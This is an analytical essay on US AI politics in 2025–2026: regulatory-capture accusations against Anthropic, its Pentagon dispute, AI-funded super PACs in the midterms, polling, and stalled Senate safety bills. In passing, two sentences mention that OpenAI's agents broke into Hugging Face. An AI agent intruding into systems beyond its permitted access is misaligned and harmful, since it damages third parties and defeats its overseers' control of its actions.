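Thomas Massie distrusts Congress because technology executives fund the politicians who are supposed to regulate them. Some of Trump's allies more narrowly distrust the companies that ask for rules, especially Anthropic. They accuse it of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this idea in 1971, arguing that industries usually seek regulation for their own benefit. A licensing rule, for example, can keep new competitors out.

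### The charge against companies that warn of danger

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Large firms can bear the cost of safety rules.
2. Small developers, and those who publish open models, cannot.
3. Fear of a catastrophe wins support for such rules.
4. A large firm that warns of catastrophe therefore gains if people believe it, so lawmakers should discount what it says.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups. Wilcox (2026) repeated the accusation in a Blaze Media opinion column, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, after Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Wilcox complained that the company had cast suspicion on open models and pushed for federal restrictions that could hold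 back its competitors.

The regulatory capture argument can hold even if supporters of AI regulation are sincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because the laws closed their legal competitors. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, applied the comparison to AI safety in a 2023 essay. A researcher who fears AI and an executive who wants fewer rivals can ask for the same law, so Anthropic cannot rebut the argument just by showing that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is sincere.

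In a letter to Amodei on 5 October 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused him of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's share sale, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. Moreno said he could not understand how the company could ask Americans for their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He noted that Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and wanted him to talk more about how AI can defend the country.

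Securities law partly answers Moreno's question, because it requires a company to tell investors about serious risks. It is harder to explain why a company would build something it considers so dangerous. Anthropic has long argued that others will build powerful AI anyway, and that it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. People who want to pause AI development consider this an excuse for racing.

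His letter also fits poorly with the capture theory, because warnings of extinction are an expensive way to win favorable rules if they frighten investors. Wilcox, however, thinks the company's campaign helped it reach a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. Neither man offers evidence of how the warnings affected the share price.

On the left, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their allies dismiss predictions of doom as a sales pitch. *Public First*, a page in technology writer Molly White's election-spending tracker at Citation Needed, reports that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its business. Unlike Sacks, who wants fewer rules, most of the left-wing critics want more rules and less company influence over them.

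### Whom the rules exempt

Most of the startups Sacks wants to protect fall below the computation and revenue thresholds in the state frontier laws and the FRONTIER Act. The burden could still fall unevenly on the companies the laws cover. Suppose safety plans, reports and audits cost each large developer $5 million a year. Moreno wrote that a valuation of nearly $2 trillion would be about 42 times Anthropic's revenue, which implies revenue of about $48 billion.

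| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost of the stricter duties | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $20 million | None | 0% |
| Challenger just above the state threshold | $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| Company the size of Anthropic | $48 billion | $5 million | About 0.01% |

With these hypothetical costs, the challenger pays about 100 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic does. A cost of 1% of revenue is unlikely to put the challenger out of business, but a long wait for a license might. Capture is therefore a more serious danger under a licensing system, where officials can delay a newcomer's product, than under a law that requires reports.

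A revenue threshold also gives little relief to a large company that publishes its models. SB 1047's duty of care over modified copies would have burdened such a company more than a rival selling access to a closed model, but SB 53 has no such duty. The second premise of the capture argument was therefore fairly strong against SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, but is weak against SB 53, which he signed.

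Amodei replied to Sacks that same month. He said that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and he pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller firms. This is a good answer about startups, but it does not settle whether Anthropic would gain from rules that burdened large competitors with open models.

### Did the companies support rules that cost them money?

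Anthropic supported SB 53, but the law added little to its expenses because the company already published a safety plan. Its support therefore doesn't show whether it was motivated by sincere concern for safety or by self-interest.

Anthropic's position on SB 1047 is more informative, because the bill would have exposed the company to damages and fines. Anthropic first asked Scott Wiener to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, then cautiously supported the amended bill, which still carried some legal risk for the company.

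The biggest companies have not united behind safety rules, which counts against the simplest version of the theory, that such rules mainly protect those companies. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and its president, Greg Brockman, is a leading donor to a campaign against stricter AI laws. Meta has set aside tens of millions of dollars for its own political committees. A rule can still favor one large firm over another, so lawmakers need to ask who would benefit from each proposal.

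In June 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for more safeguards against bioweapons, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Competitors might agree like this because they are acting as a cartel or because the danger is real.

### Does a motive make a warning false?

A company's motive affects how strongly its warning counts as evidence. Suppose someone thinks a danger has a 5% chance of being real. If a company would warn about it whether or not it was real, the warning is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 5%. It should not fall to 1%, because the company's motive is not evidence of safety.

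A warning deserves more weight when giving it harms the person who gives it. If the probability of danger starts at 5%, and a researcher is four times as likely to resign in protest if the danger is real, a resignation raises that probability to about 17%. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is evidence of this kind, though the factor of four is probably too high, because a company with thousands of employees will have a few who resign over almost anything.

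Some of the best-known warnings come from people outside the AI companies. Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026) names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among those who fear that the technology could turn against humanity. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Bengio has spent most of his career at a university. Neither needs rules that protect Anthropic's market share, so Sacks's theory does not explain why they agree with Amodei, though they could still be wrong.

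Investors in AI profit if rules stay light, so their statements that the danger is exaggerated deserve similar skepticism. Evidence that does not depend on anyone's good faith is more useful, such as the records that let outside investigators trace how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Bernie Sanders both distrusts the AI companies and believes their warnings. In an August 2026 letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, he reminded them that they had promised to stop if AI became too dangerous and told them to "stand by your words". He used their warnings as a reason to restrain them, which is nearly the opposite of what a company seeking regulatory capture would want.

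### The Pentagon dispute

The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic began over who decides how the military may use AI. Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models ran on classified networks. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses of the models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

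The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law should set limits on the armed forces, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a military operation. It also said it had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a picture of someone's life.

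Hegseth gave Amodei until 27 February to agree. Officials threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, the law many Republicans had accused Biden of abusing when he used it only to require reports. Amodei said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the demand. When the deadline arrived, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

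Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked Trump's instruction and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. By then Anthropic had kept both of its limits and lost Pentagon business, but other agencies could still use its products. Neither ruling was a final decision on the law.

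The government was entitled to buy from someone else. It was much harder to justify calling an American company a security threat for refusing to change its terms, particularly when officials had also threatened to force the company to keep supplying them.

The dispute fits poorly with the capture theory, because a company seeking favorable rules does not usually pick a public fight with the officials who write them. Anthropic did benefit commercially from its refusal. Claude's app rose to first place in Apple's store that weekend, and some customers may trust a company more for refusing a government. But Anthropic could not have known that these benefits would make up for the lost contracts, and its share prospectus later warned investors about risks from government action, according to Stan.

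### The memo and the accord

Relations improved in April, when some officials put aside their complaints, but the administration still handled new models erratically. In August, five Senate Democrats criticized its "haphazard responses" to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026).

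In the week of 21 September, after Amodei called for slower AI development, a memo about him circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, reported that a Trump political adviser outside the White House wrote it. The memo focused on effective altruism, a movement that ranks causes by how much good they do and has put a lot of money into AI safety. The adviser accused the movement of building "the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare.

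The memo named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network, and noted that Daniela's husband had led a philanthropy concerned with AI safety. It also listed causes likely to offend conservatives, including abortion and veganism, but did not tie them directly to Amodei.

Amodei has denied belonging to the movement, and his sister told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) describes a January essay in which Amodei warned of grave risks but rejected "doomerism" and its exaggerated language.

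Most of the memo has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, since people's concern about shrimp doesn't make them wrong about hacking. Its "pipeline" claim is fairer, because if the same donors fund many of the researchers who issue warnings, agreement among ten of them may be weaker evidence than ten independent opinions. The memo could have pursued that point by examining who paid for particular studies.

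On 29 September, five days after the story appeared, Amodei went to the White House and signed the accord on company safety controls. Both sides had reasons to set the quarrel aside. An accord on frontier models would have looked weak without one of the leading developers, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to investors who worried about its relations with the government. The attacks continued, and Moreno sent his letter six days after the signing.

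### Who pays for the election groups

The companies' disagreements also reached the 2026 elections through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). White's tracker and one run by the publication Transformer compile those filings. Transformer explains its method in *About This Tracker*.

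| Network | Largest disclosed donors | Spending on candidates | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | $37.6 million in 50 races | 50% for Republicans, 28% for Democrats, 22% against Democrats |
| Public First | Public First Action, a nonprofit to which Anthropic gave $20 million | $26.4 million through its two party committees | 68% for Democrats, 27% for Republicans, 5% against Republicans |
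| Meta's committees | Meta | $1.9 million by late June, in state races | Republicans in Texas, Democrats in Illinois |

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. It spends on Democratic candidates through Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission, and it added a committee to support data centers late in the campaign. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the network's fundraising at $80.8 million, less than the $100 million or more it advertised. The difference may be pledges or money for Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

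Public First formed to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, runs its Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy. Its Republican committee is Defending Our Values. Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

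The filings show little about where Public First's money originally came from. According to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*, the two committees had raised $29.2 million by the end of September, about 95% of it from Public First or its nonprofit. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's organizers said in June that they had raised $80 million. Anthropic gave a quarter of that, so most of the money came from donors whom voters cannot identify. Public First should expect criticism for this because it campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent.

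Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money, and Anthropic employees, including him, gave about $3.2 million in total. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company has also given the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that it not spend them on elections. This condition has limited effect, because a nonprofit that can pay for its lobbying with restricted money has more unrestricted money left for campaigns.

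Meta's two largest committees barely took part. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, listed their $45 million and $20 million as dormant in June. The smaller committees worked in state politics, where many AI laws begin. One spent more than $1.2 million on state races in Texas, according to the Texas Tribune (2026).

Few of the advertisements were about AI. Political Bytes (2026) and Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads* both report that the rival networks talked about immigration and health care instead. This makes sense if the aim is to elect a friendly lawmaker, because voters care more about those subjects. A victory is therefore almost no evidence of what voters want from AI policy.

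### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, the state lawmaker who cosponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025. According to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), he "wasn’t even close to frontrunner status" then, and the attack helped his campaign.

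Bores had worked for Palantir, a data company that supplies immigration authorities, and said he had quit over its work for them. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked him for the job, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the group's donors. The group said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI.

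Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Public First's Democratic committee spent $13.2 million to help him according to White's tracker, or $15 million according to Transformer's. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the total for Bores, including money from other groups that favor AI safeguards, at $19 million, more than twice what Leading the Future spent.

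Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). Lasher took 39% of the vote and Bores came second. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had contributed $10 million to help Lasher. On election night, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you".

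Leading the Future nominally beat Public First in this race, but Lasher had also cosponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same agenda on AI. Leading the Future therefore spent $8.2 million without keeping a supporter of regulation out of the seat, and Public First spent even more on a candidate whose main rival largely agreed with him about AI.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that favors AI regulation, said the backlash against the attacks had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He may be right, but the attacks also brought in the money that paid for Bores's own television advertisements, and nobody can tell from one election whether sympathy or the advertisements helped him more. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is also a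 signal to other politicians. A lawmaker in another state might avoid an AI bill after seeing what happened to Bores, even if the attacks did not decide his race.

That deterrent works only if politicians expect the group to do it again. An article republished by Encode cites a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy who thought another negative campaign on this scale was unlikely.

### The midterm record

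AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The two main networks spent $50.7 million of it in primaries, and 42% of that went to the fight over Bores, according to Sledge's analysis. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' spending had gone to contested general-election races.

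Leading the Future's committees made their largest general-election investment in South Carolina, spending $4.8 million to support Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The network also spent about $590,000 on Aaron Flint, a Republican House candidate in Montana, who lost too.

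In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future spent about $260,000 supporting Jared Moskowitz, the Democratic incumbent, and Public First spent about $857,000 supporting his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. Public First's Republican committee could claim a victory in Nebraska, where it spent about $274,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts, but the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million on the same side.

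In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost. Democrats made large gains nationally, so many of those candidates would probably have lost anyway, and the results are weak evidence that voters were punishing candidates backed by AI money.

### Why a win rate proves little

Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which claimed success in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92%. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's money went to candidates who lost.

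A group can produce a record like that without changing a single result. Suppose it spends in 45 safe races, where its candidates have a 98% chance of winning, and five toss-ups. If its money has no effect, it should expect about 44 wins in the safe races and two or three in the toss-ups, for a win rate of 93%.

A poor record can understate a group's influence. If a group supports ten underdogs and raises each one's chance of winning from 20% to 35%, it will on average lose six or seven of the races but win one or two more than it would have otherwise. After the 2012 elections, the Washington Post concluded from early results that outside money had made no discernible difference in most contests, according to the journalism review CJR. The results alone could not support that conclusion, because they did not show how the candidates would have done without the money.

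The same caution applies to a figure in White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. By the morning after the election, cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a declared winner. Fairshake supplied much of that money, including most of what the groups spent in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, so the figure is weak evidence about the AI groups in particular.

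A better test would compare similar races with and without the spending, or measure opinion before and after the advertisements ran. Researchers would also have to look for influence that doesn't appear in election results, such as a senator dropping an AI bill because a super PAC has money to spend, even if it never buys an advertisement. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but members of the new Congress will know that Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

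## The search for a cross-party bill and what voters want

The midterm results are a poor guide to what Americans want from AI policy, because few campaigns were about it. In surveys on the subject, large majorities of both parties favor safety rules. Congress had still passed no law on frontier models by December 2026. Public support is broad but vague, senators disagree about who should test models and whether states may keep their own laws, and the president has called the most serious fears about AI a hoax.

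### What Democrats and Republicans tell pollsters

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security, asked Americans to choose between two policies. The government could maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or it could develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, and 9% chose faster development.

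The Pew Research Center has asked whether people worry more that government will go too far in regulating AI or that it won't go far enough. It has also asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party with that party.

| Survey | Date and sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
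| Pew | August 2024, 5,410 adults | Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 64% | 55% | 9 points |
| Gallup | April–May 2025, 3,128 adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
| Pew | June 2025, 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 point |

Nine points is a small gap in American politics. The parties are usually more than 50 points apart on whether gun laws should be stricter.

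In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cited in December 2026, 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Newsweek does not give the results by party, but the total limits how far apart the parties can be. If Republicans make up 30% of adults, then 70% of them would have favored guardrails even if the remaining 9% of respondents were all Republicans.

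Republicans and Democrats differ more about whom they trust to regulate AI. Pew found in 2025 that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. Trump's return to the White House probably explains part of that difference. His return also gives Democrats a reason to defend state laws, since voters who want strict rules may doubt that his officials would enforce federal ones.

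Support for rules in general does not imply support for a pause or ban on development. Gallup's question presented slower development as a side effect of safety rules, and neither answer mentioned competition with China, the main Republican argument against restraint. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults about stronger measures, and 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who might be satisfied by a good enough test. The institute also campaigns for such limits, so its choice of questions deserves more scrutiny than Gallup's.

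### Has AI become a partisan issue?

Polarization is a widening of the gap between the parties over time, so measuring it requires repeated surveys. Pew has asked for years whether Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. In November 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats said they were more concerned. By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%. The gap shrank from 14 points to one, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

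On this measure, Americans became more worried and less divided. Democrats changed much more than Republicans, and the shift began before Trump returned to office. But the question measures a feeling, and people who are equally worried can want different laws.

The Pew and Gallup surveys also came before September 2026, when Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Republican voters may have since moved toward his view, as many did in an experiment that the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope published in 2019. They told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy, told others that he supported a conservative one, and told a third group nothing about his view. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told Trump held, especially those who knew little about politics or identified strongly with the party.

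None of the policies in that experiment concerned AI. The effect could be large for AI because most people know little about frontier models and have no settled opinion on policies such as licensed auditors. But Republicans are also hearing from Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, who disagree with the president, and Trump has signed an accord on AI's dangers even though he mocks them. A good experiment would describe the same AI testing rule to randomly chosen groups, tell one group that Trump opposes it, and compare the answers.

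### The Thune-Klobuchar plan

The most serious attempt to turn this support into federal law in 2026 came from Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee. Sources told Semafor that the senators' draft was the only option with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

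Thune and Klobuchar had tried before with their AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which would have set up a certification system for AI. It was one of several AI bills that passed the Commerce Committee in the previous Congress. According to IAPP, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said those bills "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", the session between an election and the start of the new Congress.

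The senators had not published a text by mid-September 2026, but people involved in the talks described four main provisions to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of a model that it judged unsafe.
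- A company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- States could not enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as help with designing nuclear or biological weapons.

The commerce secretary might also be able to ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

On paper, this was stricter than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would require companies to undergo tests but not to pass them. The powers the Republican leader was discussing resembled those in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed in 2024. Both included a duty of care and a way to stop a dangerous release.

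The senators had not settled details that would determine how strong those powers would be, such as which side would have to win in court first. Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March, officials object, and a judge needs six weeks to decide. If the government has to win before it can stop the release, the model comes out on time unless the judge grants an emergency order. If the company has to win before it can go ahead, it waits until mid-April even if the model turns out to be safe.

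### Why the talks stalled

The senators had come close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to a Punchbowl News report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. The company wanted the bill to require developers to tell the public about the risks of their systems, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. The disclosure requirement would have added little to Anthropic's work because it already published much of this information, while injunctions could have delayed its products. Its objection also has a reasonable basis, because a power with no end date could outlast the emergency that justified it.

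Cruz had reportedly been considering 29 July for a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that he canceled the markup planned before the August recess and said he wanted to focus on child safety.

In September the main dispute was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cantwell, who was not one of the negotiators, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. She posted her concerns on X as the talks ran into trouble, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

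The senators also described the danger differently. Cruz spoke of "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", while Cantwell added sophisticated cyberattacks. Cyberattacks had made the subject urgent that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A law limited to the threats Cruz named would not have covered that kind of incident, although it would have been easier to write and to defend to his party.

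They also disagreed about preemption. Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This kind of disagreement can defeat a bill even when most senators want a law. Suppose a poll finds that 85 of the 100 senators want a federal law on AI safety, but 35 of them will vote only for one that overrides state laws, 35 only for one that leaves state laws alone, and 15 for either. Each version would get 50 votes, ten short of the 60 needed to end debate.

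Most Republican leaders felt little pressure to settle these disputes before the election. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution ready for a vote. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, only days after Anthropic's employees had issued their warnings. Thom Tillis of North Carolina disagreed with Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, but he wanted the industry to write the first rules, with Congress perhaps making some of them law.

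Congress also had little time left to pass a bill. Rozen noted that the House planned to meet for only one more week before the election and the Senate for three. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged Congress to favor "meaningful action over policy perfection" before it adjourned. That is good advice if a weak law would be easy to strengthen later, but lawmakers who opposed preemption had reason to doubt this, because a weak law could remove state protections immediately.

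By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Two weeks earlier, John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican whose kill-switch bill Rand Paul blocked, thought an AI bill would certainly be impossible before the midterms and probably during the lame-duck session too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

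Trump's opposition made each of these problems worse. Republican senators had little reason to accept a difficult compromise on preemption or testing if the president might veto the result and criticize them for voting for it. But the reported disputes would have existed without him, and Democrats were on both sides of some of them.

### Democrats between compromise and a pause

Democrats agree more on the urgency of AI than on what to do about it. In May 2025, former president Barack Obama drew attention to how quickly AI would affect jobs and the economy. In September 2026, Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, cited Lori Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing about AI. Trahan's partnership with the Republican Jay Obernolte is the party's main attempt at compromise. Their June draft addressed catastrophic risk, and it also responded to workers' fears with a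 rule that would have made companies report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

Jeffries's praise did not settle the matter, since the House Democrats' own AI commission had rejected that draft. Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, said the commission's statement "only speaks for itself" and did not bind the party, Roll Call reported. He shared Trahan's sense of urgency but argued that a bill needs support from organizations and colleagues before its sponsors can expect it to pass. His advice is sound, but it also applies to him, because the unions and civil liberties groups that opposed Trahan's draft cannot supply the Republican votes a bill needs in the Senate.

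Lieu has also looked for Republican partners. With Nathaniel Moran of Texas, he proposed a bill that would require a kill switch in powerful frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Kennedy's Senate bill would let the companies decide when to shut a model down, a difference that matters most when a company does not want to shut down a profitable one.

Other Democrats want more than testing and shutdown powers. In September Representative Ro Khanna of California proposed certification of new models, a new federal agency, and liability and criminal penalties for companies. Two years earlier he had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may always have preferred federal rules to state ones. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona also called for aggressive federal oversight in September and accused Trump of dismissing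 the need for guardrails, according to *Gallego Warns AI Could Become ‘Monster on the Loose’* (2026), a post on the liberal website Blog for Arizona.

Elissa Slotkin of Michigan went further in December. She called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models and building new data centers, and for an end to sales of powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). The two pauses resemble Bernie Sanders's proposals, and the chip ban resembles Hawley's and Bannon's.

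Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, presents this combination as a matter of national security. It addresses the objection about China better than a pause alone, because losing American chips would slow Chinese laboratories while American laboratories were paused. But Chinese laboratories would not stop, and China's own chips would matter more the longer the American pause lasted.

Her support matters politically because she is not from the party's left wing. Before December, opponents could describe a development pause as the position of Sanders and his allies. That became harder after a senator with a background in intelligence, from a state Trump carried in 2024, endorsed one.

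### AI in the contest for Senate leader

The divide also appeared in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer for majority leader after the midterms. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men that the next leader should have a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he asked for outside evaluation of AI models and measures against cyberattacks and biological threats. He also asked the party to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.

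Van Hollen answered with a plan that included mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and liability for developers, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). He also wanted stronger export controls and more oversight of how the AI industry finances itself.

Schumer won the leadership vote among Democratic senators. Beto O'Rourke, a former Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that Schumer had "thus far failed to respond with the urgency this crisis demands" (O'Rourke (2026)). Schumer's 2023 AI forums had led to a policy roadmap but no law. His victory is weak evidence that Democratic senators prefer a cautious approach to AI, because a leadership vote also depends on fundraising, loyalty and many other issues.

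### What the midterms show about AI

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with up to 56 Senate seats and about 255 in the House. Hickenlooper noted that they had won Senate races in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas for the first time in decades. He wanted Democrats to use the next two years to show that they could deliver on "affordability, accountability, and AI safety".

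Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", but Smith found that it was rarely the headline issue. Both can be right, because candidates can talk about a subject often without it deciding how people vote. The rival super PACs advertised mainly on other subjects, which suggests that their consultants agreed with Smith.

The results are hard to interpret. In Michigan's Senate race, for example, a voter who wanted to slow AI down could have chosen either candidate. The Republican nominee, Mike Rogers, had called for slower AI development, and the winner, Abdul El-Sayed, had backed proposals like Sanders's.

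Technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the election, and Smith suggests that investors expected a less friendly Congress. The drop is evidence of what investors thought Democrats would do with power, but it does not show why voters elected them.

A better test would be a large survey asking voters to name, without a list, the issue that decided their vote. Lists can inflate a subject's importance by reminding people of it. Until such data exist, Democrats can fairly claim that they won after promising to act on AI, but not that they won because of that promise.

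### Slotkin's joint committee and its rivals

Several Democrats want Congress to create a new committee on AI before it writes a law. In a post on 7 December, Slotkin (2026) proposed a bipartisan joint committee of the House and Senate "with full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry", modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy created in 1946. Van Hollen also wanted a joint committee, while Hickenlooper suggested a Senate select committee to complement the existing committees. Lieu had privately urged House Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the majority, according to Solender.

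The atomic energy committee was unusually powerful. It had nine members from each chamber, and officials had to keep it fully informed about the nuclear program. Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills directly to the House and Senate, though only the full chambers could pass them. Slotkin's phrase "full power to pass laws" therefore presumably means the power to write bills and bring them to a vote.

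Such a committee could fix the problem of AI policy being split among several committees. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee has the main AI safety bills, the Judiciary Committee handles liability, and other committees cover energy, intelligence and the armed forces. A single committee could agree on one text for both chambers and build a staff who understood the technology. With access to classified tests, its members could also judge whether a model was as dangerous as its developer or its critics claimed.

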